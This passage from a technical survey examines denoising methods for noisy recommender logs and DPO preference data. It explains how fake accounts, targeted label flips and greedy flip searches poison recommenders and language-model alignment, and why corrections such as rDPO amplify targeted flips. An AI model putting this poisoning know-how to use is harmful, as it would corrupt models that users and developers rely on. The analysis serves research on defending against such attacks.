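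Their method, adaptive denoising training, acts while the losses still differ. One version, the truncated loss, ignores the worst-fitting clicks. At training step $T$ it uses the drop rate

$$r(T)=\min(aT,\;r_{\max}).$$

The rate starts at zero because an untrained model can't tell good clicks from bad ones. It then rises steadily to a cap, which limits how much data the method can lose. Each step works as follows:

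1. Take a batch of clicks and add an equal number of randomly sampled non-clicks.
2. Compute every loss with the current parameters.
3. Multiply the drop rate by the size of the whole batch, round down, and discard that many clicks, starting with the highest loss.
4. Update the parameters using everything that is left.

Suppose a batch holds five videos clicked by someone who mostly watches cooking videos and five that this person didn't click. The drop rate rises to a cap of 10% at step 10,000. At step 6,000 the rate is 6%, and 6% of ten videos is less than one, so the method drops nothing. At step 10,000 it drops one click. The table uses made-up losses to show the weight each click gets at step 10,000. The last column shows the weights under the reweighted loss, the other version of the method.

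| Clicked video | Predicted probability | Loss | Truncated | Reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bread recipe | 0.80 | 0.22 | 1 | 0.96 |
| Knife review | 0.60 | 0.51 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Restaurant tour | 0.45 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.85 |
| Gardening tips | 0.30 | 1.20 | 1 | 0.79 |
| Boxing match | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0 | 0.55 |

In ordinary training, the boxing match would have the largest effect of the five clicks, about 34% of the total, because it is the most surprising. The truncated loss removes it. Removing it is right if a friend borrowed the phone and wrong if the viewer has just taken up boxing, but the loss is 3.00 in both cases. The 10% drop rate also removed 20% of the clicks, because the rate is calculated over the whole batch, including the non-clicks, which the method never discards. If the viewer would have loved one of the five unclicked videos but never saw it, its false 0 stays in the batch.

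The reweighted loss keeps every click but multiplies its loss by $p^\beta$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of a click. Values of $\beta$ between 0.15 and 0.3 worked best, and the table uses 0.2. This correction is mild, since the boxing match still accounts for about 25% of the total effect. Non-clicks are weighted by $(1-p)^\beta$, so they count for less when the predicted probability of a click is high.

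In the extended version of the paper, Wang and colleagues checked which Amazon book purchases the truncated loss had dropped. It removed nearly half of the false positives, but only about 10% of the purchases it dropped were false positives, compared with 7% in the whole dataset. These figures imply that it dropped about a third of all purchases, and dropping a third at random would have removed about a third of the false positives. Average accuracy still rose by 5% to 16% in those early tests, depending on the recommender, so some of that gain probably came from something other than removing false positives.

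The 2020 paper also assumes, in a footnote, that false positives are a minority of the data. This assumption does not hold for Adressa, where 59% of clicks fail the ten-second test. On that dataset, the truncated loss changed the share of satisfying articles that reached readers' top 20 by less than 2%, and with NeuMF the share fell.

### Trusting what several models agree on

A single model can be wrong about which clicks are odd, so another family of methods compares several models. *Learning Robust Recommenders through Cross-Model Agreement* (2021) reports that different models agree more about clean examples than about noisy ones. Its method, DeCA, uses disagreement to find noise. DeCA treats a click as more reliable if two models assign it probabilities of 0.70 and 0.65 than if they assign it 0.70 and 0.10. It applies the same test to non-clicks, so it can also find items that a user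 would have liked.

BOD, a 2023 method, compares loss functions instead of models. It has the same two-level form as the injector's problem, but its outer level chooses a weight for each logged interaction instead of choosing fake entries. *ANCHOR* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes BOD as assuming that an interaction is more likely to be clean if different loss functions give consistent results for it.

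Both methods assume that a mistake affects each model or loss differently. That is plausible for a stray tap, but much less so for systematic noise. If a high position on the page brings thousands of clicks to the same dull videos, two models trained on that log can both learn to predict those clicks, and their predictions will then agree.

Computing agreement also takes a lot of memory. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Entity Reliability to Clean Feedback*, measured the memory needed to train NeuMF on Yelp reviews. Ordinary training used 6.5 gigabytes, BOD used 14.8 and DeCA used 25.3.

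### Judging each user separately

A single loss threshold for all users can misclassify genuine clicks by people with unusual tastes as noise, because those clicks can have higher losses than the mistaken clicks of more predictable users. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this overlap in losses on the MIND news dataset in *Personalized Denoising Implicit Feedback for Robust Recommender System*. They added random interactions equal to 30% of the genuine ones and trained LightGCN, a recommender that passes information along the network of users and items. Across all users, about 20% of genuine interactions and 18% of random ones had losses in the range where the two groups overlap. Within each user's own history, the figures were 4% and 3%.

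Their method, PLD, draws a small pool of clicks at random from one user's history and picks one of them to train on. A click with loss $l_i$ has the probability

$$P_i=\frac{e^{-l_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-l_j/\tau}},$$

where the sum runs over the pool and $\tau$ controls how strongly PLD favours low losses. If the pool is the five clicks in the table and $\tau=1$, their chances are 36%, 27%, 20%, 14% and 2%, instead of 20% each. At $\tau=0.1$, PLD would pick the bread recipe 94% of the time. Redrawing the pool at each step keeps one easy click from dominating the training.

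PLD never permanently discards a click. That helps users who make no mistakes, because dropping a fixed 10% of their clicks would remove only genuine ones. The supporting theorem assumes that a user's false clicks have a higher average loss than the genuine ones, that the losses of both have the same spread, and that genuine clicks are far more numerous. For example, if a user has 30 genuine and 9 false clicks whose average losses differ by 1, then with a large pool and $\tau=1$, the share of training steps spent on false clicks falls from 23% to about 10%.

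If the average losses are equal, PLD has no benefit. It could also harm a user with one main interest and one minor one, because sincere clicks on the minor interest may have the highest losses in their history.

### Scoring users and items

Some people click aimlessly, and some items are clickbait. Liu and colleagues found that the share of false positives ranges from 0 to 100% across users and across items, so their method, EARD, scores each user and each item as well as each interaction.

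After every pass through the data, EARD scores each interaction by the share of interactions whose loss is at least as high. It also ranks users by average loss and spaces their scores evenly between a chosen minimum for the worst fit and a chosen maximum for the best, and it scores items the same way. The interaction's weight in the next pass is the product of its own score, its user's score and its item's score. For example, a click that fits better than 70% of the others, from a user with a score of 1.0 on a clickbait item with a score of 0.6, gets a weight of $0.7\times1.0\times0.6=0.42$. Because EARD uses ranks, one enormous loss can't distort the scale.

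The benefit of scoring users and items varied. With NeuMF on film ratings, the interaction scores alone produced nearly all of the improvement in ranking quality. On Yelp, adding the user and item scores produced more than half of the improvement.

EARD assumes that a high average loss means low reliability. A sincere user with eccentric tastes may also have a high average loss, and so may a good item that few people have seen.

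### Simulating mistakes

ANCHOR, by Li and colleagues, creates mistaken clicks with known labels and trains a classifier to recognise them. A language model writes a profile of each of about 1,000 users from their history. A recommender then supplies candidate items, and the language model picks some that the user might click for a bad reason. It simulates accidental taps and clicks made out of passing curiosity, because the title is catchy, because the item is popular, or because it is at the top.

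ANCHOR also generates harder cases, which look close to the user's interests but don't reflect a lasting preference. The classifier scores them, and the language model writes the next batch using a summary of which ones were hard to detect. Four rounds were enough in the tests. ANCHOR then runs the classifier on the real log and removes every interaction whose estimated probability of being noise exceeds a threshold.

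The method works only if simulated mistakes resemble real ones. In one experiment on a book dataset, LightGCN placed 21.4% of held-out books in readers' top ten without denoising and 25.1% with ANCHOR. When Li and colleagues replaced the simulated mistakes with random items, the figure fell to 19.6%, which is worse than without denoising.

This evidence has two weaknesses. The classifier's clean examples are the sampled users' real interactions, which contain the mistakes ANCHOR is supposed to find. The tests also ignore ratings, so recommending a book the reader bought and hated counts as a success. They measure how well the system predicts behaviour, which may differ from how well it satisfies people.

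### Natural mistakes and added noise

Most tests of denoising use ratings or reading time to decide which interactions were mistakes, or false positives. Researchers leave these in the training data but remove them from the test data. The definition of a mistake varies, even for MovieLens, a standard collection of film ratings. A mistake has meant a rating below three stars in one study, three or fewer in another, and anything below five in a third. A four-star rating therefore counts as a mistake only in the third study.

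Other tests add noise. Zhang and colleagues added random interactions amounting to 10% to 50% of the genuine ones, and in another test added three per user. Li and colleagues added 5% to 20% and called the additions "adversarial", but didn't describe how they chose them.

Random interactions are easy for a loss-based method to handle because most fall on items unlike anything the user enjoys, which gives them high losses, and no single item receives many. ANCHOR's failure when trained on random items suggests that random interactions are also a poor substitute for honest mistakes. They are even less like fabricated engagement, which an injector can tailor to the tastes of a chosen audience.

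The choice of loss function also matters. Wang and colleagues built and tested their method with cross-entropy, which scores one interaction at a time. Zhang and colleagues tried it with a pairwise loss, which compares a clicked item with an unclicked one. On MIND with no added noise, ordinary LightGCN placed 8.2% of the held-out articles in users' top 20, compared with 7.2% for the reweighted loss and 6.7% for the truncated loss. Both versions improved on ordinary training when used with cross-entropy and a simpler recommender.

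### Six methods on equal terms

Results from different papers often conflict, so *Are We Really Making Recommendations Robust?* (Zeng, Lu and Zhang, 2025) tests six methods under the same conditions: the truncated loss, the reweighted loss, DeCA with and without pre-training, DCF, and UDT. DCF drops some suspicious clicks and relabels others. UDT models a user's willingness to act separately from the action itself. The paper leaves out BOD because BOD's developers evaluated it directly on the test set.

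They trained four recommenders on three datasets, 73 combinations in all, with two or three random seeds for each. The table gives the percentage of satisfying test items that reached users' top 20, first with ordinary training and then with whichever denoising method did best.

| Recommender | MovieLens | Adressa | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| GMF | 11.8, 12.0 (reweighted) | 21.8, 21.8 (truncated) | 4.4, 5.7 (DCF) |
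| NeuMF | 11.8, 12.2 (reweighted) | 31.2, 31.4 (DeCA, pre-trained) | 3.8, 5.0 (DCF) |
| CDAE | 11.5, 12.7 (reweighted) | 31.0, 31.9 (DeCA) | 5.8, 7.1 (UDT) |
| LightGCN | 12.8, 13.8 (truncated) | 22.3, 22.5 (DeCA, pre-trained) | 5.3, 5.8 (DCF) |

No method was consistently best. The reweighted loss worked best for NeuMF on MovieLens, but on Adressa it cut NeuMF's score from 31.2% to 11.3%. Picking the best method from the table's test results also overstates the benefit of denoising, because an engineer has to choose a method beforehand, without clean test data.

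One difficulty is deciding when to stop training. Engineers usually keep the version of the model with the lowest loss on a separate validation set. In these experiments, as in ordinary practice, the validation set contained false positives and the test set did not, so the version with the lowest validation loss was often not the best one. On MovieLens, almost all the models were still improving after many passes through the data, whereas training in many earlier papers had stopped after ten. The guarantee that the better model can still be identified from a large noisy sample doesn't apply here, because click errors aren't uniform and the validation score is a loss instead of a count of disagreements.

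Zeng and colleagues trained the recommenders in the ordinary way but ignored the 20% of validation interactions with the highest losses when choosing which version to keep. On MovieLens, this came close to the best denoising method and sometimes beat it. With GMF, for example, it scored 12.3%. It made little difference on Yelp and mostly lowered scores on Adressa. This approach also uses the small-loss rule, so it has the same weakness.

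The results were most worrying on Adressa, where most clicks are false positives. Every method did best early in training and then got worse, so the final score depended largely on whether training happened to stop at the right time. Zeng and colleagues conclude that denoising is essentially ineffective at such high noise rates. That may be right, but Adressa also has only about two clicks per user, as they acknowledge, and the effects of high noise and scarce data can't be separated using one dataset.

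### Rare items and the small-loss rule

Loss-based denoising can also push recommendations towards items that are already popular. A model has few examples of a rare item to learn from, so even a sincere click on one may have a high loss. In a 2026 study, Zeng and colleagues found that early in GMF's training on Yelp, satisfied users' interactions with rare items had higher losses than false positives did. The small-loss rule would therefore have dropped those interactions before the false positives.

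They measure the effect by comparing how much weight training gives to popular and rare items. If $n_H$ and $n_T$ are the numbers of positive labels on popular and rare items, and $\bar w_H$ and $\bar w_T$ are their average weights after denoising, the ratio is

$$B=\frac{\bar w_H\,n_H}{\bar w_T\,n_T}.$$

Suppose popular items have 80% of the clicks and rare items have 20%, a ratio of 4. If denoising gives popular items an average weight of 0.9 and rare items 0.6, the ratio rises to 6. Zeng and colleagues prove that the ratio rises whenever weights fall with loss and the losses on rare items are shifted upwards. They don't claim that losses always follow this pattern, but in their experiments denoising often reduced the number of different items in users' top 50 lists. This might explain how the truncated loss could improve accuracy while discarding so many satisfactory purchases, since a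 recommender can score fairly well by favouring popular items.

Their remedy, PAD, weakens denoising for less popular items. If a denoising method gives a click the weight $w$, PAD replaces it with

$$1-s_i+s_i\,w,\qquad s_i=\left(\frac{\text{popularity of item } i}{\text{popularity of the top item}}\right)^{\eta}.$$

With $\eta=0.5$, the setting they mostly used, an item with 1% of the top item's popularity has $s_i=0.1$. If the boxing match in the earlier example were the most popular video on the site, its weight would stay at 0.55. If it had 1% of that popularity, its weight would rise to 0.95.

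PAD gave the best accuracy on most measures with GMF and NeuMF. But ordinary training beat every denoising method, including PAD, with LightGCN on Yelp. Zeng and colleagues suggest that LightGCN already smooths out some noise by combining information from neighbouring users and items. They report results from single runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

PAD assumes that people who click a rarely shown item probably meant to, because prominent placement can't have caused many of those clicks. This is reasonable for honest users, but fabricated clicks on a rarely shown item also keep almost their full weight.

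## Why corrections for random noise fail against targeted labels

Methods that clean or correct a noisy log assume that false labels are hard to fit, that different models disagree about them, or that they fall evenly across the data. Honest mistakes often meet these assumptions, but false labels from accounts run by one operator may not. Some of the methods then favour the false labels over the honest ones.

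### Fakes that are easy to fit

A false click has a high loss when it contradicts what similar users do. If enough fake accounts behave alike, the model learns their behaviour as the pattern, and honest behaviour has the high loss instead. Suppose a site shows a video to 50 genuine fans of cooking videos, and 5 of them click it. An injector adds 200 accounts with cooking histories, all of which click it. A model that can't tell the two kinds of account apart sees 205 clicks from 250 impressions, so it predicts an 82% chance of a click. Each fake click then has a loss of 0.20, and each of the 45 honest non-clicks has a loss of 1.71.

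The small-loss rule now downweights honest non-clicks more than fake clicks. With $\beta=0.2$, the reweighted loss gives the fake clicks a weight of 0.96 and the honest non-clicks a weight of 0.71. If training repeatedly refits the model with updated weights, the prediction settles at about 87%, so a method meant to clean the log makes the fake clicks slightly more effective.

The truncated loss keeps every non-click but discards a quota of clicks. It keeps a fake click with a loss of 0.20, so it fills the quota with honest people's clicks that are hard to predict. Methods that score whole accounts may do no better. EARD rates users by their average loss, so it would probably rate a fake account full of bestsellers as more reliable than a real person with odd tastes.

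The reversal happens only if the fake accounts outnumber the honest users who disagree with them. With 20 fake accounts instead of 200, the model predicts a 36% probability of a click. Clicks have a loss of 1.03 and non-clicks 0.44, so the rule penalises the fake clicks, as intended, and also the five honest ones.

The best evidence that planted examples can be easy to fit comes from image classifiers. In a backdoor attack, someone adds a mark to some training images and gives them all the same label, so that the trained model assigns this label to any image with the mark. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) compared nine such attacks and found that, in all of them, the average loss on the planted images fell much faster than the loss on clean ones during the first few passes through the data. In six, it was almost zero after two passes. *BackdoorBench* (2024) found the same in most cases, though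 one attack, BadNets, was sometimes an exception. It also found that the planted images were learned faster when there were more of them.

*Anti-Backdoor Learning* therefore uses the small-loss rule in reverse. It treats the examples with the lowest loss early in training as suspect, then makes the model unlearn them. A recommender could not simply copy this method, because honest clicks on popular items also have low losses. A mark on an image is also a much simpler signal than a fake account's history, so a model may not learn fake clicks as quickly as planted images.

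Other attacks aim to change the model's prediction for one chosen image. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) reports that the harmful planted images are neither those with the highest loss nor those the model is least confident about. Dropping high-loss images during training removed more clean images and failed to eliminate the harmful ones. An attack can therefore get past a loss filter even if its examples aren't unusually easy to fit.

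### Models that agree about the fakes

Comparing several models does not help if they are all trained on the same fake clicks. In the cooking example, two models trained on the log would both predict a click with a probability of about 82%. DeCA treats clicks as reliable when two models agree on them, so it would accept the fake ones. The models are more likely to disagree about a genuine but unusual click, because each has only a few loosely related examples to base its prediction on.

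Training the models on different users doesn't solve the problem either. If each model gets a random half of the accounts, each half has about 100 fakes and 25 genuine users, and both models still predict about 82%. Using models with different designs doesn't help much, because the earlier film experiments showed that fakes tuned on one recommender keep much of their effect on others. BOD has a similar weakness. It looks for interactions that give consistent results under different loss functions, and a consistent pattern of fakes can fit well under all of them.

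### Denoisers tested against injected accounts

If these arguments are right, denoising will do little against fake accounts, but few experiments have tested this directly. In the experiments for their survey of robust recommenders, Zhang and colleagues test attack defences on injected fake users, but test the truncated loss, BOD, PLD and DeCA only on random misclicks. Researchers still use these denoisers as standard baselines. In 2026, for example, Li and colleagues compared ANCHOR with the truncated loss, DeCA, BOD and two newer methods.

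A 2024 study of attacks on recommenders by Zhang and colleagues provides one direct test. It includes StDenoise, a method that tries to clean noisy interactions from the log. The base recommender used matrix factorisation, and the fake users promoted unpopular items that never reached anyone's top 50 without an attack. The table shows the rate at which promoted items reached the top 50 with StDenoise, divided by the rate with no defence, so a value above 1 means that denoising helped the attacker.

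| Fake profiles | Gowalla (check-ins) | Yelp (businesses) | MIND (news) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random filler | 1.4 | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| Popular filler | 1.4 | 2.5 | 0.2 |
| Optimized, DP attack | 1.5 | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Optimized, Rev attack | 1.4 | 2.2 | Out of memory |

Denoising made the attack more successful in nine of eleven cases, but it worked well against two of the three attacks on MIND. Results varied a lot between runs, and in one case on Yelp the standard deviation was more than half the mean. When there was no attack, StDenoise also made the recommender find fewer of the items that genuine users went on to choose, on all three datasets.

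This is reasonable evidence that denoising is not a reliable defence. It is weaker evidence for the explanations above, because StDenoise is only one method and the experiment did not record which interactions it removed. A better test would run the truncated loss, DeCA and PLD on the same injected profiles and count how many fake and genuine clicks each discarded.

### What an average flip rate leaves out

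Corrections based on a flip rate undo the average effect of the flips, on the assumption that they are spread evenly, without identifying which labels are false. They fail if someone has chosen which labels to flip.

Suppose items A and B have 100 labels each, with true positive rates of 60% and 40%. If 30% of the labels flip at random, subtracting 0.3 from each observed rate and dividing by 0.4 recovers the true rates, apart from chance error. An adversary who flips the same number of labels, 60, could reverse every positive label on A. The observed rates would then be 0% for A and 40% for B, and the correction would turn these into an impossible $-75\%$ for A and 25% for B, increasing B's false lead from 40 percentage points to 100.

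The correction multiplies every gap by $1/(1-2\eta)$, or 2.5 here, because random flips would have shrunk the gap by that factor. The order of A and B was already wrong, and this scaling does not change it. The scaling matters more for a language model trained with DPO, because the size of a gap determines how often the model gives each answer.

Measuring the flip rate more accurately does not fix this. In the earlier example of 30 reversed labels in a log of 10,000, an engineer who checks 1,000 random labels by hand will find about three flips. Three are enough for a rough estimate of the overall rate, but too few to show reliably that one item is under attack.

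### How the correction enlarges a flip

The factor $1/(1-2\eta)$ also appears in the training steps of rDPO, the version of DPO that corrects for a known flip rate. It is easiest to derive for a log-linear model. Such a model describes each prompt $x$ and answer $y$ by a fixed list of numbers $\psi(x,y)$, and gives the answer a probability proportional to $e^{\langle\theta,\,\psi(x,y)\rangle}$. Training changes only the weights $\theta$. For a pair with preferred answer $y_w$ and rejected answer $y_l$, let

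$$v=\psi(x,y_w)-\psi(x,y_l).$$

The model's lead for the preferred answer is then $z=\beta\langle\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}},\,v\rangle$, where $\theta_{\text{ref}}$ holds the weights of the reference model. The gradient of the ordinary DPO loss $\ell(z)=-\ln\sigma(z)$ is

$$-\bigl(1-\sigma(z)\bigr)\beta v.$$

Swapping the two answers reverses the signs of $v$ and $z$, which changes the gradient to $\sigma(z)\beta v$. The new gradient differs from the original by $\beta v$. This difference does not depend on the current weights $\theta$, so a flip shifts the gradient by the same vector throughout training.

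Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) proved this in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* and used it to design attacks. (Offline RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback using preferences collected beforehand.) An attacker who has the data can work out the effect of every possible flip before training starts, then look for a set of pairs whose vectors add up to the shift needed for training to produce the attacker's chosen model. Finding the smallest such set is computationally hard in general, but a greedy search can come close. The descriptions have a length of at most 1, so one flip shifts the total gradient by at most $2\beta$. If the required shift has length $G$, the attacker needs at least $G/(2\beta)$ flips.

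The corrected loss is $\tilde\ell(z)=\ell(z)-\eta z/(1-2\eta)$, as derived in the discussion of random noise. The extra term adds $-\eta\beta v/(1-2\eta)$ to the gradient, and a flip reverses its sign. One flip therefore shifts the corrected gradient by

$$\beta v+\frac{2\eta}{1-2\eta}\,\beta v=\frac{\beta v}{1-2\eta}.$$

At $\eta=0.3$ this is 2.5 times the shift in ordinary DPO. The same factor appears in the earlier example of a model with a lead of 3 points, where the DPO weights for the honest and reversed labels (0.05 and 0.95) add up to 1 and the rDPO weights (0.80 and 1.70) add up to 2.5.

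Larger shifts do no harm if the flips are random, because the correction also pushes every pair the other way. Let $\bar v$ be the average of $v$ over all pairs, using the true labels, and let $\bar v_F$ be the average over the flipped pairs. If a share $\eta$ of the labels is flipped, the errors in the average gradient are

$$\text{DPO: }\;\eta\beta\,\bar v_F,\qquad \text{rDPO: }\;\frac{\eta\beta}{1-2\eta}\,\bigl(\bar v_F-\bar v\bigr).$$

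Random flips are a representative sample of the log, so $\bar v_F$ is close to $\bar v$ and the rDPO error is nearly zero. Suppose $\beta=1$, $\eta=0.3$, and the average of $v$ along one direction is 0.1 for the whole log. With random flips, the error along that direction is 0.03 for DPO and about zero for rDPO. If an adversary instead flips an unrepresentative set of pairs with an average of 0.5, the error is 0.15 for DPO and 0.30 for rDPO.

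Along a single direction, the correction does more harm than good once $\bar v_F$ exceeds $\bar v/(2\eta)$. At a flip rate of 30%, that threshold is only about 1.7 times the average for the whole log. At 5%, it is ten times the average. The correction is therefore most likely to backfire when the assumed flip rate is high, which is when it would help most if the noise were random.

### An experiment with 48,000 flips

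In October 2026, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, compared several versions of DPO under random and chosen flips. They trained on 160,000 pairs from Stanford Human Preferences, a public dataset derived from Reddit. A small, frozen language model turned each prompt and answer into 384 numbers, and a log-linear model learned from those. Apart from a control with clean labels, they flipped 30% of the training pairs, or 48,000, in one of three ways:

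- Random flips fell on pairs drawn at random, and the results are averages over ten draws.
- Highest-impact flips fell on the pairs with the longest vectors $v$, where the two answers differ most.
- Targeted flips came from the greedy search. Its target was the mirror image of the cleanly trained model, as far from the starting point as that model but in the opposite direction.

The table shows the damage to each model as the average difference between its probabilities and those of ordinary DPO trained on clean labels, over 5,000 held-out prompts with 100 candidate answers each. The difference is measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

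| Method | Clean labels | Random flips | Highest-impact flips | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| rDPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Dr. DPO | About 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |
| KLDPO | 0.089 | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.107 |

The last three columns have the same number of flips, yet the targeted flips did seven times as much damage to ordinary DPO as the random ones. Yang and colleagues gave rDPO the true flip rate, so its failures aren't due to a poor estimate. rDPO removed about three-quarters of the damage from random flips, but it roughly doubled the damage from the highest-impact flips and nearly quadrupled the damage from the targeted ones.

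The trained weights show a similar pattern. The target model was about 40 units from the cleanly trained one. Targeted flips moved ordinary DPO by 31 units, and moved rDPO and Dr. DPO by 54 to 58, more than the attacker intended.

Dr. DPO is a soft version of the small-loss rule. At the setting used here, it weights each pair in proportion to the probability the model gives the recorded winner. If the model correctly favours one response by 3 points, an honest pair gets about 20 times the weight of a reversed one. But once the model has learned the attacker's labels, the honest pairs that contradict them get little weight. Yang and colleagues add that a clean pair can also have a high loss because the comparison is difficult. This may be why Dr. DPO did worse than ordinary DPO even with random flips.

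WDPO and KLDPO stayed close to 0.10 in every column. They address distribution shift, where the people or prompts in deployment differ from those in the training data. WDPO adds a penalty that grows as the model's weights move away from the starting model. KLDPO gives extra weight to pairs with a high loss, the opposite of what Dr. DPO does. Under targeted flips, WDPO and KLDPO ended up much closer to the clean model than ordinary DPO did.

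This stability had a drawback when nobody was attacking. With clean labels, both methods were more than twice as far from the clean model as ordinary DPO was with 30% of its labels flipped at random. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) explains that such methods can be too cautious because they prepare for the worst change in prompts, answers and labels together, including a shift towards prompts that hardly ever occur. However, the divergence measures only distance from ordinary DPO, so the experiment can't show whether the two methods' answers were actually worse.

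Yang and colleagues also tested their own defence, which removes the pairs whose flips could do the most damage. It worked very well against the highest-impact flips but needed an extra penalty to help against the targeted ones.

### Smaller attacks, other models and injected pairs

A flip rate of 30% is severe, and Yang and colleagues call it a stress test rather than an estimate of real attacks. Attackers may need far fewer flips. *SAFER* (2025) cites work in which flipping 0.3% of preference labels manipulated a reward model and got past conventional defences. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) also cites earlier findings that existing defences gave limited protection.

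If an engineer sets $\eta$ to match a small attack, the correction has little effect. At $\eta=1\%$, it strengthens each flip by only 2%. But engineers choose $\eta$ to account for all the errors in the log, and random errors can be common in preference data. Suppose 30% of the labels are wrong at random and an injector flips another 1%. The correction removes the bias from the random errors, but it also makes each of the injector's flips 2.5 times as strong. It restores the honest signal too, which the random errors had shrunk to 40% of its size, so the injector's flips are about as strong relative to that signal as before. The correction may still be worth using, but it doesn't protect against the injector.

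Log-linear models are much simpler than the language models used in practice. In a neural network, the shift from a flip changes during training, so an attacker can't calculate it exactly in advance. The correction still enlarges the shift by $1/(1-2\eta)$ at every step, because that part of the derivation uses only the shape of the loss. Yang and colleagues ran a small neural network test that did not include rDPO or Dr. DPO. The closest evidence is the earlier experiment by Xu and colleagues on Pythia-1B, where rDPO failed on clustered flips even though they weren't aimed at a target.

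The results for targeted flips also come from one fixed attack, in which the attacker could see the whole dataset and knew how training worked. Few outsiders have that much access or can flip other people's labels, so they are more likely to add pairs of their own. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) studies such injected pairs, but leaves attacks on robust versions of DPO to later work.

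The formulas suggest that rDPO would handle injected pairs badly too. In ordinary DPO, an injected pair loses its influence as the model learns it, but in rDPO at $\eta=0.3$ its weight never falls below 0.75. Pairs from honest users on similar prompts would counteract this, but an injector can choose topics that few honest users write about.

### Where random-noise corrections still work

Corrections for random noise are still useful when errors are spread evenly across items, even if machines produce them. Suppose a crawler that opens every link accounts for 5% of each item's impressions. Items with true click rates of 10% and 12% then have observed rates of 14.5% and 16.4%. The items are still in the right order, and an engineer who knows the crawler's share can recover the true rates by subtracting 5 percentage points from each observed rate and dividing by 0.95.

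Denoisers also do well on the noise they were designed for. In the survey's experiments on MIND, 10% random misclicks reduced the ranking accuracy of ordinary matrix factorisation by 22%. The reduction was 18% with the truncated loss, 19% with DeCA, 11% with BOD and 9% with PLD. All four were also more accurate than ordinary matrix factorisation without added misclicks.

Untargeted bot traffic can still be uneven across items. If the crawler makes up 10% of the first item's impressions and 2% of the second's, the observed rates are 19.0% and 13.8%, and the worse item appears better. Subtracting a single average share from both would not restore the order. The engineer would need the crawler's share for each item, or a way to identify and remove its visits.

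## Why new and rarely seen items are easy to manipulate

A new item has little genuine data to outweigh fake clicks. In the earlier example, an item with a click rate of 10% and 10,000 impressions needs 228 fake clicks to overtake a rival at 12%. With 1,000 impressions it needs 23, and with 100 it needs only 3. The same 228 fake clicks could promote 76 items with 100 impressions each.

Three extra clicks are also hard to notice. After 100 impressions, chance alone shifts a 10% click rate by about 3 percentage points, so 13 clicks instead of the expected 10 could easily be due to chance. But chance raises the rates of some new items and lowers others, while an injector consistently raises the rates of the items they promote.

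Many items have this little data. A cold-start item has little or no logged behaviour yet, and the long tail is the many items that each receive few interactions. Kuaishou receives tens of millions of new videos every day.

### The weight of a few fakes

The same thing happens in recommenders that use vectors. One common way to fit an item's vector $\mathbf{h}_i$ is regularized least squares, which holds the user vectors fixed and minimises

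$$\sum_u\bigl(y_{ui}-\langle\mathbf{w}_u,\mathbf{h}_i\rangle\bigr)^2+\lambda\lVert\mathbf{h}_i\rVert^2.$$

The second term keeps the vector short when there is little data. In the simplest case, all users have the same vector of length 1. If an item has $n$ honest interactions with an average label of $\bar y$, and $m$ fake clicks with a label of 1, its score is

$$\frac{n\bar y+m}{n+m+\lambda}.$$

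If an item has $n$ honest interactions and $m$ fake ones, the fakes have a weight of $m/(n+m+\lambda)$. With $\lambda=5$, five fake clicks have a weight of 25% if the item has 10 honest interactions, and 0.5% if it has 1,000.

Differences between users help the injector. If honest users' vectors spread evenly over $d$ directions, $n$ honest interactions provide only about $n/d$ interactions' worth of evidence in each direction. If $m$ fake accounts all point the same way, their weight in that direction is $m/(n/d+m+\lambda)$. With $d = 64$, an item with 640 honest interactions has only ten interactions' worth of evidence per direction, so five fakes again have a weight of 25%. Real tastes cluster, so an item has more protection than this among common kinds of user and less among unusual ones.

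A large weight doesn't guarantee a recommendation, though, because a rare item usually starts with a low score and the fakes have to lift it past thousands of other items.

### Early experiments on unpopular items

Experimenters usually measure an attack's success by the hit ratio, the share of real users who see the promoted item in their top 10 or 20 recommendations. In *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Huang, Mu and colleagues (2021) attacked NeuMF with full knowledge of the model and its training data. Their Last.fm music dataset had 701 users and 1,594 artists. They removed artists with fewer than 10 interactions and called those with 10 or 11 unpopular.

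Adding 3% fake users raised the average hit ratio of ten unpopular artists, meaning the share of listeners with the artist in their top ten, from 0.0003 to 0.0086. The 21 fake accounts were about twice the number of real users who had interacted with each artist, and they put the artist in the top ten of about six listeners. For randomly chosen artists, the hit ratio rose from 0.0024 to 0.0144. This was a sixfold increase, compared with 29-fold for the unpopular artists, but it put the random artists in more additional listeners' top tens. On a small film dataset, unpopular films ended with a slightly higher hit ratio than randomly chosen ones, at 0.0111 compared with 0.0100.

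Huang and colleagues suggest that unpopular items show larger relative gains because they face less competition. Promoting an item also tends to raise the ranking of related items, which then compete with it for the same places, and an unpopular item has few related items.

Fang and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2018 when they attacked a random-walk recommender. On Amazon video data, 1% fake users raised the hit ratio of items with at most five ratings from 0.0001 to 0.0576, about 580-fold. For random items it rose from 0.0019 to 0.0625, or 33-fold. The average item had only 4.5 ratings, so most of the random items must have been rare too, which may help explain why the two groups ended with similar hit ratios. On film data with about 59 ratings per item, the same attack raised the hit ratio of unpopular films from 0 to only 0.0042. Simpler attacks had no measurable effect on these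 films, even with 5% fake users.

These multiples are large mainly because rare items start near zero. In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Neighborhood-based Recommender Systems*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2019) compared three kinds of target item in a recommender that relies on similar users. The cold-start items had fewer than five ratings and almost never appeared in anyone's top 20, while the warm items already reached more than 10% of users. The table shows hit ratios before and after an attack with 1% fake users.

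| Dataset | Cold-start items | Random items | Warm items |
|---|---|---|---|
| FilmTrust | 0.0% to 8.3% | 0.6% to 8.8% | 40.0% to 48.0% |
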